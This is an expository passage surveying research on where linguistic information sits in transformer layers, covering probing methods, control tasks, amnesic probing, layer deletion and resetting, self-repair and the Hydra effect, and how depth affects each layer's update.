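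*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) identifies a further weakness of scalar mixing by comparing BERT with two relatives, XLNet and ELECTRA. If one layer's vectors are much shorter than the others', a probe needs a large weight just to bring them up to size. XLNet's embeddings are far shorter than its later states, so a large weight on them is weak evidence about their content. BERT's vectors have similar lengths at every layer, so this problem affects the original study less than later ones that copied its method.

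Fayyaz and colleagues instead probed each layer separately and measured how compactly one could transmit the labels to someone who already had that layer's states. If the states make the labels easy to learn, the message is short:

compression = N × log2(K) / (length of the message in bits)

Here N is the number of examples, K is the number of possible labels, and the numerator is the length of the message without using the states. A compression of 1 means that the states did not shorten the message. On this measure, XLNet's linguistic information was concentrated in earlier layers than BERT's, and ELECTRA's in deeper ones. The researchers suspect that the training objectives explain the difference. BERT and XLNet must predict a particular word, which may push more abstract information out of the last layers, while ELECTRA only decides whether each word in a text is the original or a replacement.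 If they are right, where this information is concentrated depends on what the network must output as well as on the structure of language.

### Gains over the layer below

As in the example of 24 blocks, a high probe score after layer 6 does not mean that layer 6 added much. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore measured each layer against the one before it:

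gain at layer l = Accuracy(h_l and h_(l−1) together) − Accuracy(h_(l−1) alone)

The probe receives both states in the first term so that information layer l has discarded does not lower its gain. Kunz and Kuhlmann then divided each positive gain by the sum of all positive gains to get each layer's share.

They applied this to BERT models for seven languages. For words whose tag in the sentence was not their most common one (such as a word that is usually a noun but is used as a verb), tagging accuracy peaked at layer 6.1 on average. The largest single gain came at layer 1.3 on average, and the first three layers supplied about 76% of the total gain. Most of the information behind the apparent mid-network peak had therefore become readable several layers earlier.

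The gains for these unusual tags came earlier than those for the usual tags, though they might have been expected to come later because the unusual tags should have been harder. Kunz and Kuhlmann found the expected order only in their other comparison, between finding the word that a given word depends on (its head) and finding the head of that head. Results also differed a good deal between the seven models. For the usual tags, layer 1 supplied 44% of the gain in the Finnish model and none in the German and Turkish ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann say this casts doubt on how general such profiles are.

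This is better than raw accuracy for finding where a property becomes readable, but it still depends on what the probe can detect. A layer could do essential preparatory work and still receive a share of zero because no small classifier can use that work yet.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Part of a probe's score may come from what it learned during its own training. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word a fixed random tag from the 45 used in the real part-of-speech task. If "dog" draws tag 17, it has tag 17 in every sentence. These tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word from its state and memorising the tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

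Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of its inputs, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so nearly all of its success could have come from memorising words. When they cut the hidden layer to 10 units, real accuracy hardly changed but selectivity rose to 16.6.

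The control also changed the comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% to 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 to 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have been more accurate because the word itself was easier to recognise there. The same could happen in BERT, where word identity is clearest in the early layers and Tenney and colleagues' probes also had hidden layers. A high early score for parts of speech might then partly reflect the probe looking up each word's usual tag.

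*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes control tasks, pointing out that success on random tags may not be due to the probe alone, because the tags depend only on word identity, which the model's states contain. The paper's own probe, which prompts the model, scored 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, although other tests indicated that it learned little by itself. Low selectivity therefore calls for more tests and does not prove that the property is absent.

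Researchers still use the method. Barez and colleagues include it in their 2026 survey, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to newer models. That paper's probes predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will help when copied into another run. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To test for this, the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the control, so they detected something beyond position. Designing a good control requires guessing which shortcut a probe might use, and the shortcut will be different for other data.

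*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, January 2026) makes a broader criticism. The researchers took BERT's embeddings for several hundred nouns and trained a model to predict properties that people had listed for each thing, such as what it is made of or what category it belongs to. The model scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.27 obtained by predicting the lists from themselves, which was low because the lists are so sparse. But when the researchers replaced the correct categories with random ones, the score fell only to 0.23, so the 0.25 is not evidence that BERT knows that a dog is an animal.

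Abdelhalim and colleagues overstate their result when they say that shuffling all the properties left scores nearly as high, since the score dropped from 0.25 to 0.10. The small effect of random categories is also less surprising given that all the other properties stayed correct. Their experiment used only layer 0, so it doesn't directly test profiles across layers. It does show that a probe's score means little unless it is compared with the best score the data allow and the score with the meaning taken out.

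They also object that, by the middle layers, the state at a word's position mixes information from many words and so no longer stands for that word. This is a serious problem for diagrams that treat attention as links between words, but less of one for the pipeline study, which used probes to detect this kind of context from other words. The steady word positions that Niu and colleagues found also suggest that information about a verb's tense, for example, mostly stays at the verb's position.

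### Twenty-five models, two properties

If layer profiles were mainly an accident of BERT or of one dataset, they should change completely in other models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes in six languages on 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They tested for a word's lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

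Linear probes showed much the same pattern in all the models. Their accuracy in recovering the lemma was 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers and fell with depth, in one model from 0.9 to 0.3. Their accuracy on inflection stayed around 0.9 to 1.0 in all layers in most cases. At least one property therefore has a consistent relation to depth across very different transformers, so such profiles are not all noise.

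This is limited support for the pipeline, because Li and Subramani did not test syntax, semantic roles or coreference, and one of their two properties had no preferred layer. The early peak for the lemma also follows largely from how transformers work. The embedding table has one entry per token, so word identity is available at layer 0, and later layers can only preserve or obscure it. Selectivity for the lemma was near zero, as expected when the real task is mostly recognising and memorising words. Selectivity for inflection was 0.4 to 0.6 in most languages, which is better evidence that the models represent a general property.

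Together with the earlier results, this supports limited claims, for example that a classifier of this size can read this property after layer 3 but not after layer 1, in this model and on sentences like these. Such claims could help an engineer choose which layer to monitor, or a researcher decide where to start looking for the computation.

### Taking a property out

These scores measure how well the probes predict tags, not how well BERT predicts words. Tenney and colleagues call an example "resolved" at the layer where a probe gets the tag right. They note that observing a pattern this way doesn't establish how the network uses it.

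To test whether BERT uses a property when predicting words, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) removed the property from BERT's final state and checked whether the predictions changed. They trained a linear probe for the property, found the directions in the state that the probe relied on, and set the state's components along those directions to zero. They then trained a new probe on the result, and repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, BERT's output step predicted the word from the modified state.

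Removing any large set of directions might do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted the word correctly 94% of the time. Accuracy was so high because the word was visible in the input in this version of the experiment. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after removing random directions |
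|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entity types | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The clearest contrast is between parts of speech and phrase boundaries. Probes could read both, but removing part-of-speech information hurt word prediction, while removing phrase-boundary information improved it very slightly. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt word prediction, though six properties are too few to say much about the general relationship.

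The result for dependencies is less convincing than the drop from 94% to 7% suggests. The method removed up to 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's state, and removing as many at random reduced accuracy nearly as much. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct dependency labels back to the model and retrained its output step, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the deletion had removed more than dependency information. The same repair brought accuracy back to 92.7% for detailed parts of speech.

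They repeated the experiment with the word hidden, as it was in BERT's training. Accuracy started at about 57%. Removing detailed parts of speech reduced it to 6%, while removing random directions reduced it to 25%. For dependencies, both kinds of removal reduced it to 4.67%, so this version of the experiment offers no evidence that BERT uses dependency information. Removing the starts or ends of phrases now lowered accuracy by about 1 or 1.5 points, slightly more than the random deletions did.

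These experiments show that BERT's output step depends on part-of-speech information in the final state, or on something closely tied to it. They don't show which layer supplied the information, which could have been in the running sum since layer 1 or even in the embedding. A probe's profile cannot settle this either, because in Okamoto and Sarti's Llama experiment the profile poorly predicted where the information mattered.

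Conversely, Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the end, so their presence in the final state would be left over from that earlier use. To test this, a researcher would have to remove the boundaries at an earlier layer and let every later layer recompute.

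## Removing layers from a trained network

Researchers can test whether a network depends on what a layer adds by removing the layer and letting every later layer recompute. This is cruder than deleting one property, such as part of speech, but it needs no labels and works on any network with residual connections. Removing a single layer often does very little damage, which does not show that the layer did very little in the intact network.

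### Counting paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie gave an early explanation of why a network might work with a layer missing, in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). They started from the running sum of updates and wrote out each block's input in full. For two blocks, this gives

h_2 = h_0 + F_1(h_0) + F_2(h_0 + F_1(h_0))

The input to F_2 has two parts, one that skipped block 1 and one that went through it. Information can therefore take four paths from h_0 to h_2: skipping both blocks, through the first only, through the second only, or through both. Each further block doubles the number of paths, so a network of n blocks has 2^n.

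The counting is easiest to follow if each block just multiplies its input by a fixed number. Three blocks then give

h_3 = (1 + F_3)(1 + F_2)(1 + F_1) h_0

Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms: 1, F_1, F_2, F_3, F_2F_1, F_3F_1, F_3F_2 and F_3F_2F_1. Deleting block 2 sets F_2 to zero, which removes the four terms that contain F_2 and leaves the other four unchanged. In a network of any depth, deleting one block leaves half of the paths. But real blocks are nonlinear, so their output does not split into separate terms like this. A path in a real network is a possible route for information, and it does not contribute a fixed share of the answer.

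The number of paths that go through exactly k of the n blocks is the number of ways to choose k blocks from n. Veit and colleagues worked with a network of 54 blocks, whose paths go through 27 blocks on average. More than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, and only one goes through all 54.

### Deleting and shuffling blocks

Veit and colleagues trained this network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and then deleted one block at a time without retraining. Deleting a block that reduces the size of the image grid had a modest effect, and deleting any other block made no noticeable difference. They did the same to a 15-layer VGG network, a plain convolutional design without residual connections, and its accuracy fell to chance whichever layer they deleted, because the only path through a plain network includes every layer.

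Veit and colleagues also tested deleting several blocks at once and, separately, swapping randomly chosen pairs of blocks. In both tests, the error rose smoothly as they deleted or swapped more blocks. Deleting ten blocks raised the error from about 6% to around 20%, and deleting 20 raised it much further. They compared the network to an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged, which also gets worse gradually as it loses members.

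Deleting blocks removes long paths much faster than short ones. If d of the n blocks are gone, the fraction of paths of length x that remain is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. After ten deletions from 54 blocks, about 34% of the five-block paths remain, 8% of the 11-block paths and less than 0.04% of the 27-block paths. Veit and colleagues argued that the short paths are the ones that matter. They measured how much gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights in training, reached the input along paths of different lengths. Almost all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of the total. They then trained a new network using a random 23 of the 54 blocks at each step, so that no path was longer than 23. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% with ordinary training, which is no real difference.

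*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) added some support for the view that a deep residual network works like a collection of shallow ones. A 14-layer network with ten residual functions side by side in each block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.61% and 6.37% for two 110-layer networks with the same number of weights. A shallow, wide network can therefore match a deep one on this task, but this does not imply that the deep one works like a collection of shallow ones.

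There is another way to read the deletion results. If each block makes a small correction to a running estimate, the loss of one correction will also do little harm, and the loss of many will do gradually more. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) takes the results as strong support for the view that neighbouring layers hold very similar representations. Its researchers also repeated the single-layer deletions on a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other raised the model's perplexity almost imperceptibly. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text: a perplexity of 20 means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.)

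### Resetting layers to their initial weights

Deleting a layer removes everything it does, including what it did before training. Zhang, Bengio and Singer tested only what a layer learned in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019). They saved a network's random initial weights, trained the network, and restored one layer's initial weights while leaving the other layers trained.

In a small fully connected network that classified handwritten digits, resetting the first layer to its initial weights severely reduced accuracy, but resetting any other layer had almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues called the first kind of layer critical and the second kind ambient. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not obviously predict which kind it was. Giving any layer in this network new random weights, instead of its initial ones, reduced accuracy to chance. The other layers had evidently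 learned to work with that layer's particular initial weights.

VGG networks followed a similar pattern, with critical layers near the input and ambient ones near the output. In the 2016 VGG result, deleting any layer of a plain network reduced it to guessing. This probably happens because the next layer receives inputs unlike those it received in training. It can't be because every layer learned something essential, since some layers can lose everything they learned with little harm.

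In residual networks, critical layers were spread through the network, often at the points where the image grid changes size. Resetting one block elsewhere had a small effect on average, raising the error of a 152-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 8.54% to 8.74%. The increase was larger in shallower networks and on harder tasks. In a 50-layer network on ImageNet, the average error rose from 34.74% to 38.54%. Whether a layer is critical therefore depends on both its position and how much spare capacity the network has for the task.

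Zhang and colleagues also trained networks in which most of the residual blocks stayed at their random initial weights. A 152-layer network trained this way had an ImageNet error of 35.75%, compared with 31.74% when all layers were trained and 41.50% when the frozen blocks were left out. The frozen blocks therefore reduced the error even though their learning share was exactly zero.

The effect of resetting layers one at a time was a poor guide to the effect of resetting several together. In a deeper fully connected network, any single layer above the first could be reset without ruining the predictions, but resetting all of those layers at once ruined them. Resetting every other layer, about half of the total, did little harm.

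### Language models: sensitive ends and a robust middle

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted one layer at a time from four GPT-2 and four Pythia language models. They also swapped neighbouring layers, so that layer 5, for example, ran before layer 4. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at choosing the next token.

The damage depended strongly on depth. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, spreading the predictions thinly over many tokens. Changes to the last layers also did considerable harm, although the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions when their last two layers were swapped. Middle layers could be deleted or swapped with little effect. Swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one of them, so the presence of a middle layer matters more than its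 position.

Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, because it converts each token into the form that all the other layers were trained to use. Newer models are also sensitive to losing their first layers. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, removed layers in pairs from Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models. In each model, three to five of the 14 to 20 pairs, usually including the first ones, more than doubled the perplexity when removed alone.

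Based on these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models work in four stages:

1. **Detokenisation.** Early layers combine the tokens of a word or name into one unit. Attention in these layers goes mostly to nearby tokens, and one head in a Pythia model carried information from the first pieces of a long word to its last piece.
2. **Feature engineering.** The next layers build up properties of meaning. A probe for whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences worked best in the middle of the network.
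3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the midpoint, many neurons jointly turn those properties into candidates for the next token. Neurons that raise the logits of a few specific tokens become common here, and are most common about 85% of the way through.
4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, neurons that lower the logits of specific tokens outnumber those that raise them, and the model narrows its choice. When the researchers ran a stretch of late layers twice, the predictions became more confident.

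The deletions support only part of this scheme. They separate the two ends of the network from the middle, but stages 2 and 3 both lie largely in the robust middle. The boundary between those stages therefore depends on the other evidence, some of which comes only from probes. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate, one layer may take part in several stages, and individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

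Which layers look dispensable also depends on the test. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) compares two methods of choosing eight layers to remove from a language model. One chose deep layers and the other chose layers nearer the middle, with no overlap. Removing the deep layers seemed to preserve performance on specific tasks better, while removing the middle layers did less harm to the prediction of ordinary text.

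### When either of two blocks is enough

Suppose blocks A and B both supply the same piece of information, and the network needs it from only one of them. Removing either block alone doesn't harm performance, because the other still supplies the information. Removing both does, because the information is then lost. A researcher who tested the blocks one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

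The interaction between two blocks is the cost of removing both, minus the sum of the two single costs:

interaction = cost(A and B) − cost(A) − cost(B)

The interaction here is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If the network instead needed both blocks, removing either or both would lower performance by 1, so the interaction would be 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The interaction is zero only if the drops from removing each block alone add up to the drop from removing both.

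One way to divide the total damage fairly between blocks is to remove them one at a time, record the extra damage from each removal, and average each block's result over every possible order. When the network needs only one of blocks A and B, removing A first causes 0 damage, and then removing B causes 1. In the opposite order, removing B causes 0 and removing A causes 1. Each block's average is 1/2, and the averages add up to the total of 1. This average is called the Shapley value, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley.

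| Case | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction | Average for each block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either block is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each block supplies half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both blocks are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |

The average corrects the mistake of giving both blocks zero, but it gives the same answer for three different arrangements. It also cannot distinguish a block in use from a backup, since A and B would each still get 1/2 if A supplied the information in the intact network and B would have done so only in A's absence. The computation needed for an exact average grows quickly with the number of blocks, and a network of 24 blocks has 2^24, or about 16.8 million, sets of blocks that one could remove.

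### The Hydra effect

Language models behave somewhat like the network with a reserve. McGrath and colleagues found that removing a layer of their 7-billion-parameter model usually did less damage than the layer's direct contribution would suggest. To find out why, they recorded every layer's direct contribution before and after a removal, on 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport an athlete played.

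In their main examples, after they disabled the attention part of an earlier layer, such as layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed much more to the right answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top choice, also lowered it less after the removal.

Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost direct contribution accounted for 92% of the variance in the size of the response. The responses appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, which some earlier researchers had suspected as the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which favors networks with backup components. McGrath and colleagues speculate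 that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would have a similar effect, though they have no direct evidence.

A removal experiment cannot show which layer is responsible for an answer when one layer supplies it and another would have supplied it otherwise. The experiment measures the combined effect of losing the first layer and the second layer's response to that loss.

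### How much of it is repair?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect when they disabled single attention heads, and on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If an attention head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is removed, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in models of several families and sizes, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later components overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

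Part of self-repair came from normalisation rather than from a response by later layers. Rushing and Nanda found repair even for heads in the last layer of a model that runs attention and MLP in parallel, where no head or MLP comes after them. As in the example of 24 identical updates, a head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the state, so rescaling makes up for part of its loss. They estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. Much of the rest came from small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier components write, and cancel less when there is less to cancel. They concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain self-repair.

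Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They think that most apparent repair comes from components that were already opposing the removed signal and simply have less to oppose once it is gone. To test this, they gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that were otherwise the same. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of switching these neurons off, the researchers changed their signal by degrees and recorded what happened to later components. If λ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for normal, 0 for no difference between true and false, and −1 for the signal of the opposite statement, then a later component's contribution to the verdict was approximately

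contribution = own part + γ × λ

where γ is a constant for that component. Suppose a component has no part of its own and γ = −1. It takes 1 away from the right verdict in normal running and 0 when the signal is gone. The removal therefore appears to trigger a repair worth 1, although the component has followed the same rule throughout. A true reserve that switched on only in an emergency would show a flat line and then a sudden rise.

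Of the 81 later components the signal could reach, 68 reliably followed a sloping line, and in 52 of those the slope was negative, so their contribution rose as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the components the researchers checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's figure, though the two studies measured different things. The results are good evidence about these components but weaker evidence for a single explanation of all self-repair, because the researchers chose components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and tested one kind of question plus one well-studied task in GPT-2 Small.

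Other researchers have also found this kind of opposition in undisturbed models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates of neighbouring layers in seven families of language models. In five of them, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tended to reverse part of the previous layer's update. When the researchers doubled a layer's update, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the update, the next layer often added something similar, most clearly in early layers. They caution that this last response may have a different cause, since an update is never missing when the model runs normally.

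Some components, however, seem to serve as backups for others. In GPT-2 Small, researchers had identified three heads that complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and eight backup heads that take over when those three are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the model's heads by the effect of removing each one. With the rest of the model intact, a backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so a search that removed one head at a time would have missed most of the backups. When the ranking instead used how much each head's importance grew after the three main heads were removed, the figure was 94%.

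*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes both kinds of response in one model. As researchers removed, one by one, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, the backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress the predicted token suppressed it less. By the tenth removal, almost no suppression remained. The researchers also tried hiding the retrieval heads' output from only these later heads. The suppressing heads again suppressed less, but the backup heads did not respond, so the removals must affect the backup heads by some indirect route.

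### Removing several layers together

If later layers make up for a missing one, removing several layers should often harm performance by more than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. *No Free Swap* (2026) gives a small example from GPT-2 Medium. Removing only layer 5, 13 or 15 raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% or 5.4%, respectively. Removing layers 5 and 15 together raised it by 11.8%, and removing all three raised it by 22.3%. Compounding explains only part of the gap, since 5.1% and 5.4% compound to 10.8%.

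Su and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale, with about 53,000 versions of four language models. They grouped layers into pairs so that they could test every possible set of up to six pairs (four in the largest model). They measured interactions as in the two-block example, using the increase in the model's loss. In Qwen3-1.7B, the increase from removing two pairs together differed from the sum of the increases from removing each alone by an average of 21% of the joint increase. For six pairs, the average difference was 50%. In Llama 3.1, the figures were 7% and 25%.

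Removing two critical pairs of layers together did far less damage than the sum of removing each pair alone, because a model that has already failed can't get much worse. For all other pairs, removing two that were close together did more damage than the sum. This extra damage shrank with distance and almost disappeared beyond about ten layers. When the researchers removed four or more pairs, the least damaging choice always kept some layers between the removed ones, and removing the best unbroken run instead gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher. LLaDA-8B, a different kind of language model, behaves similarly. According to *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026), it kept 94% of its score on school mathematics problems after losing eight layers that were not next to each other, but only 40% when neighbouring layers could be chosen.

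The extra damage may mean that neighbouring layers stand in for each other, or that removing one layer distorts the input to the others and leaves the network more fragile. A positive interaction is compatible with both explanations. The extra damage remained when Su and colleagues replaced each missing layer with its average update, so it came from losing computation that depends on the input. When they replaced the missing layers with a fitted linear map instead, the best set to remove became one unbroken run of layers, or one run and a second short one. Whether a layer is dispensable therefore depends on which other layers are missing and on what replaces it.

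Removing several layers together can also raise the loss by much less than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, built a 24-layer language model called Accordion that can run layers 7 to 18 twice in a row to improve its predictions. They switched off only the second runs, so every layer still ran at least once, and measured the increase in loss in thousandths of a nat (10 thousandths raises perplexity by about 1%). For layers 7, 8 and 9, the three separate increases added up to 24.65. Switching off all three second runs together increased the loss by 8.07, about a third as much.

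The result was similar for all four groups of three neighbouring layers that they tested, where the combined effect was 15% to 33% of the sum of the separate effects. For four groups of layers spaced four apart, such as 7, 11 and 15, it was 96% to 103%, so the effects of distant layers nearly added up. The neighbours behaved more like the two blocks that are both needed, because once one second run is gone, the next ones contribute less. The researchers say that the discrepancy does not by itself identify a mechanism. Training may be part of the reason, because Accordion was also trained to run with no second runs at all, but never with just one missing from the middle of the sequence.

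Switching off all twelve second runs together worsened performance by 13.38, while the effects of switching them off one at a time added up to 53.30. Adding up the single-layer results would therefore overstate the value of the extra computation by a factor of about four.

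## How much each layer of a language model adds

Experiments that remove layers don't settle whether a language model's layers all make small, similar corrections to the same answer or each compute something new from the output of the layers below. To help settle this, researchers have measured how far and in what direction each layer of an intact model moves the state, and how much models improve with more layers.

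### Three ways to use depth

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three regimes. In one, compositional assembly, each layer builds more abstract features from those below it, as in the account of image networks where early layers detect edges and later layers detect objects. If a network works this way, simple inputs should need fewer layers, and their hidden states should stop changing early. A deeper network should have much the same early layers as a shallower one and use its extra layers for higher abstractions.

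In procedural assembly, each layer moves the state one step along a smooth curve. A deeper network takes more, shorter steps, so it follows the curve more closely. Because the curve bends gradually, neighbouring layers should move the state in similar directions.

In ensemble averaging, every layer computes its own rough estimate of the whole transformation, and the running sum averages these estimates. Each layer's share of the total shrinks as the network gets deeper. Neighbouring updates need not be similar, because much of each one may be error specific to that layer.

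| Regime | Effect of making the network deeper | Neighbouring updates | Loss due to limited depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional assembly | New kinds of layer on top of the old ones | No fixed pattern | Depends on the data |
| Procedural assembly | Every update shrinks | Similar directions | Typically 1/depth³ after full training |
| Ensemble averaging | Every update shrinks | Weakly related directions | Typically 1/depth |

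### How far each layer turns the state

Liu and colleagues ran about 2 million tokens of web text through Pythia language models and measured the angle between the states before and after each layer. They used angles because normalisation removes most of the effect of a state's length. An angle of 0 degrees means the layer left the state's direction unchanged, and 90 degrees means the new state has no component in the old direction.

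In Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turned the state by nearly 90 degrees, and most of the layers between them turned it by around 26 degrees. The researchers clustered tokens by their 24 angles, and 99.6% of the tokens fell into a cluster that matched this pattern. The states of the other 0.4% almost stopped turning after the first few layers, and the tokens that the researchers checked from this group were the first tokens of documents.

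Compositional assembly predicts early stopping for simple inputs, but these tokens are distinguished by their position, and the size of their states may explain the early stopping instead. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report that the state at the first position can grow very large, peaking at 310 times the normal size in Llama 3.1 8B. An update of ordinary size would barely change the direction of such a state, whatever the layer was doing.

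Across Pythia models of different depths, the average turn in the middle layers was roughly proportional to 1/depth, so doubling the number of layers about halved how far each one turned the state. Liu and colleagues found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 and OPT models, except that OPT's last layer did not turn the state much. The 1/depth pattern is evidence against compositional assembly as they define it, because under that account a deeper network would keep the large early steps and add new ones.

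Some shrinking is unavoidable in a running sum, though. Ignoring the embedding, suppose that all updates have the same length and are at right angles to one another, so that no two layers do anything alike. The second update turns the state by 45 degrees because it is added to only one earlier update, while the 24th turns it by only 12 degrees because it is added to the sum of 23. A small turn late in the network is therefore not evidence that a layer resembles its neighbours.

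Gahtan and colleagues make the same point about a measure they call effective depth, which estimates how many distinct states a network passes through. It ranges from 1, if every layer's state is the same, to the number of layers, L, if the states are all unrelated. If the layers' updates are at right angles to each other, it is 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 however deep the network is. The models they tested with 7 billion or more parameters have 32 to 64 layers but scored between 1.15 and 2.30. A network whose layers all did different things would score about the same, so these scores don't show that the models waste nearly all their layers.

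Accumulation explains only part of what Liu and colleagues found. In the right-angle example, doubling the depth from 24 to 48 layers reduces the average turn from about 19 degrees to about 14, which is much less than a halving. The turns in the example also get steadily smaller from one layer to the next, whereas Pythia's middle layers each turned the state by about the same amount. Equal turns require the updates to grow along with the state.

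The angles between neighbouring updates were mostly large, meaning that the updates had little in common. A smooth curve would not produce this, but an ensemble, in which all the layers attempt the same thing, could if each layer's error is large. Suppose every update has a shared part of length 1 and an independent error of length 3. Two updates are then about 84 degrees apart, so they look almost unrelated. But over 24 layers the shared parts add up to 24, while the errors partly cancel because they point in different directions, and add up to only about 3 × √24 = 14.7.

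Patrawala and colleagues found that many layers partly reverse the previous layer's update, which neither a smooth curve nor independent errors would explain. Gahtan and colleagues, on the other hand, found that fifteen of their sixteen models scored below the right-angle value, and attribute this largely to correlated updates. Their measure compares how two layers arrange 10,000 passages relative to one another, and rotations don't affect it. Two updates can therefore be at right angles for every token and still count as similar if they separate the passages in the same way.

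### Why averaging helps in proportion to depth

The two regimes with shrinking updates differ in how much they gain from extra layers. Start with averaging. If layer l's attempt misses the right value by e_l, the average of L attempts misses it by

error = (e_1 + e_2 + ... + e_L) / L

Squaring the sum gives L squared errors, such as e_1², and many products of two different errors, such as e_1e_2. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the products average out to zero. If each squared error averages σ², what remains is

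expected squared error = Lσ² / L² = σ² / L

With σ² = 1, this is 0.042 for 24 layers and 0.021 for 48. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. It grows with the square of a small error in the final state, so the loss above its minimum also falls as 1/L.

Errors in a real network are unlikely to be fully independent. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, give an exact formula for averages with partly shared errors:

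expected squared error = C + (A − C) / L

Here A is the average squared error of one layer's attempt, and C is the average product of two different layers' errors. If A = 1 and C = 0.2, the result is 0.233 for 24 layers and 0.217 for 48. No number of layers can bring it below 0.2, because adding layers reduces only the part of the error that differs between layers.

Peng and colleagues trained small attention-only models to find the two items in a list that best matched a query and average their labels. With standard softmax attention, the loss above its floor fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers for every kind of data they tried. With linear attention, which cannot focus on particular items, adding layers stopped helping after the first one or two. One softmax layer was enough for an easier task, copying the label of the single best match.

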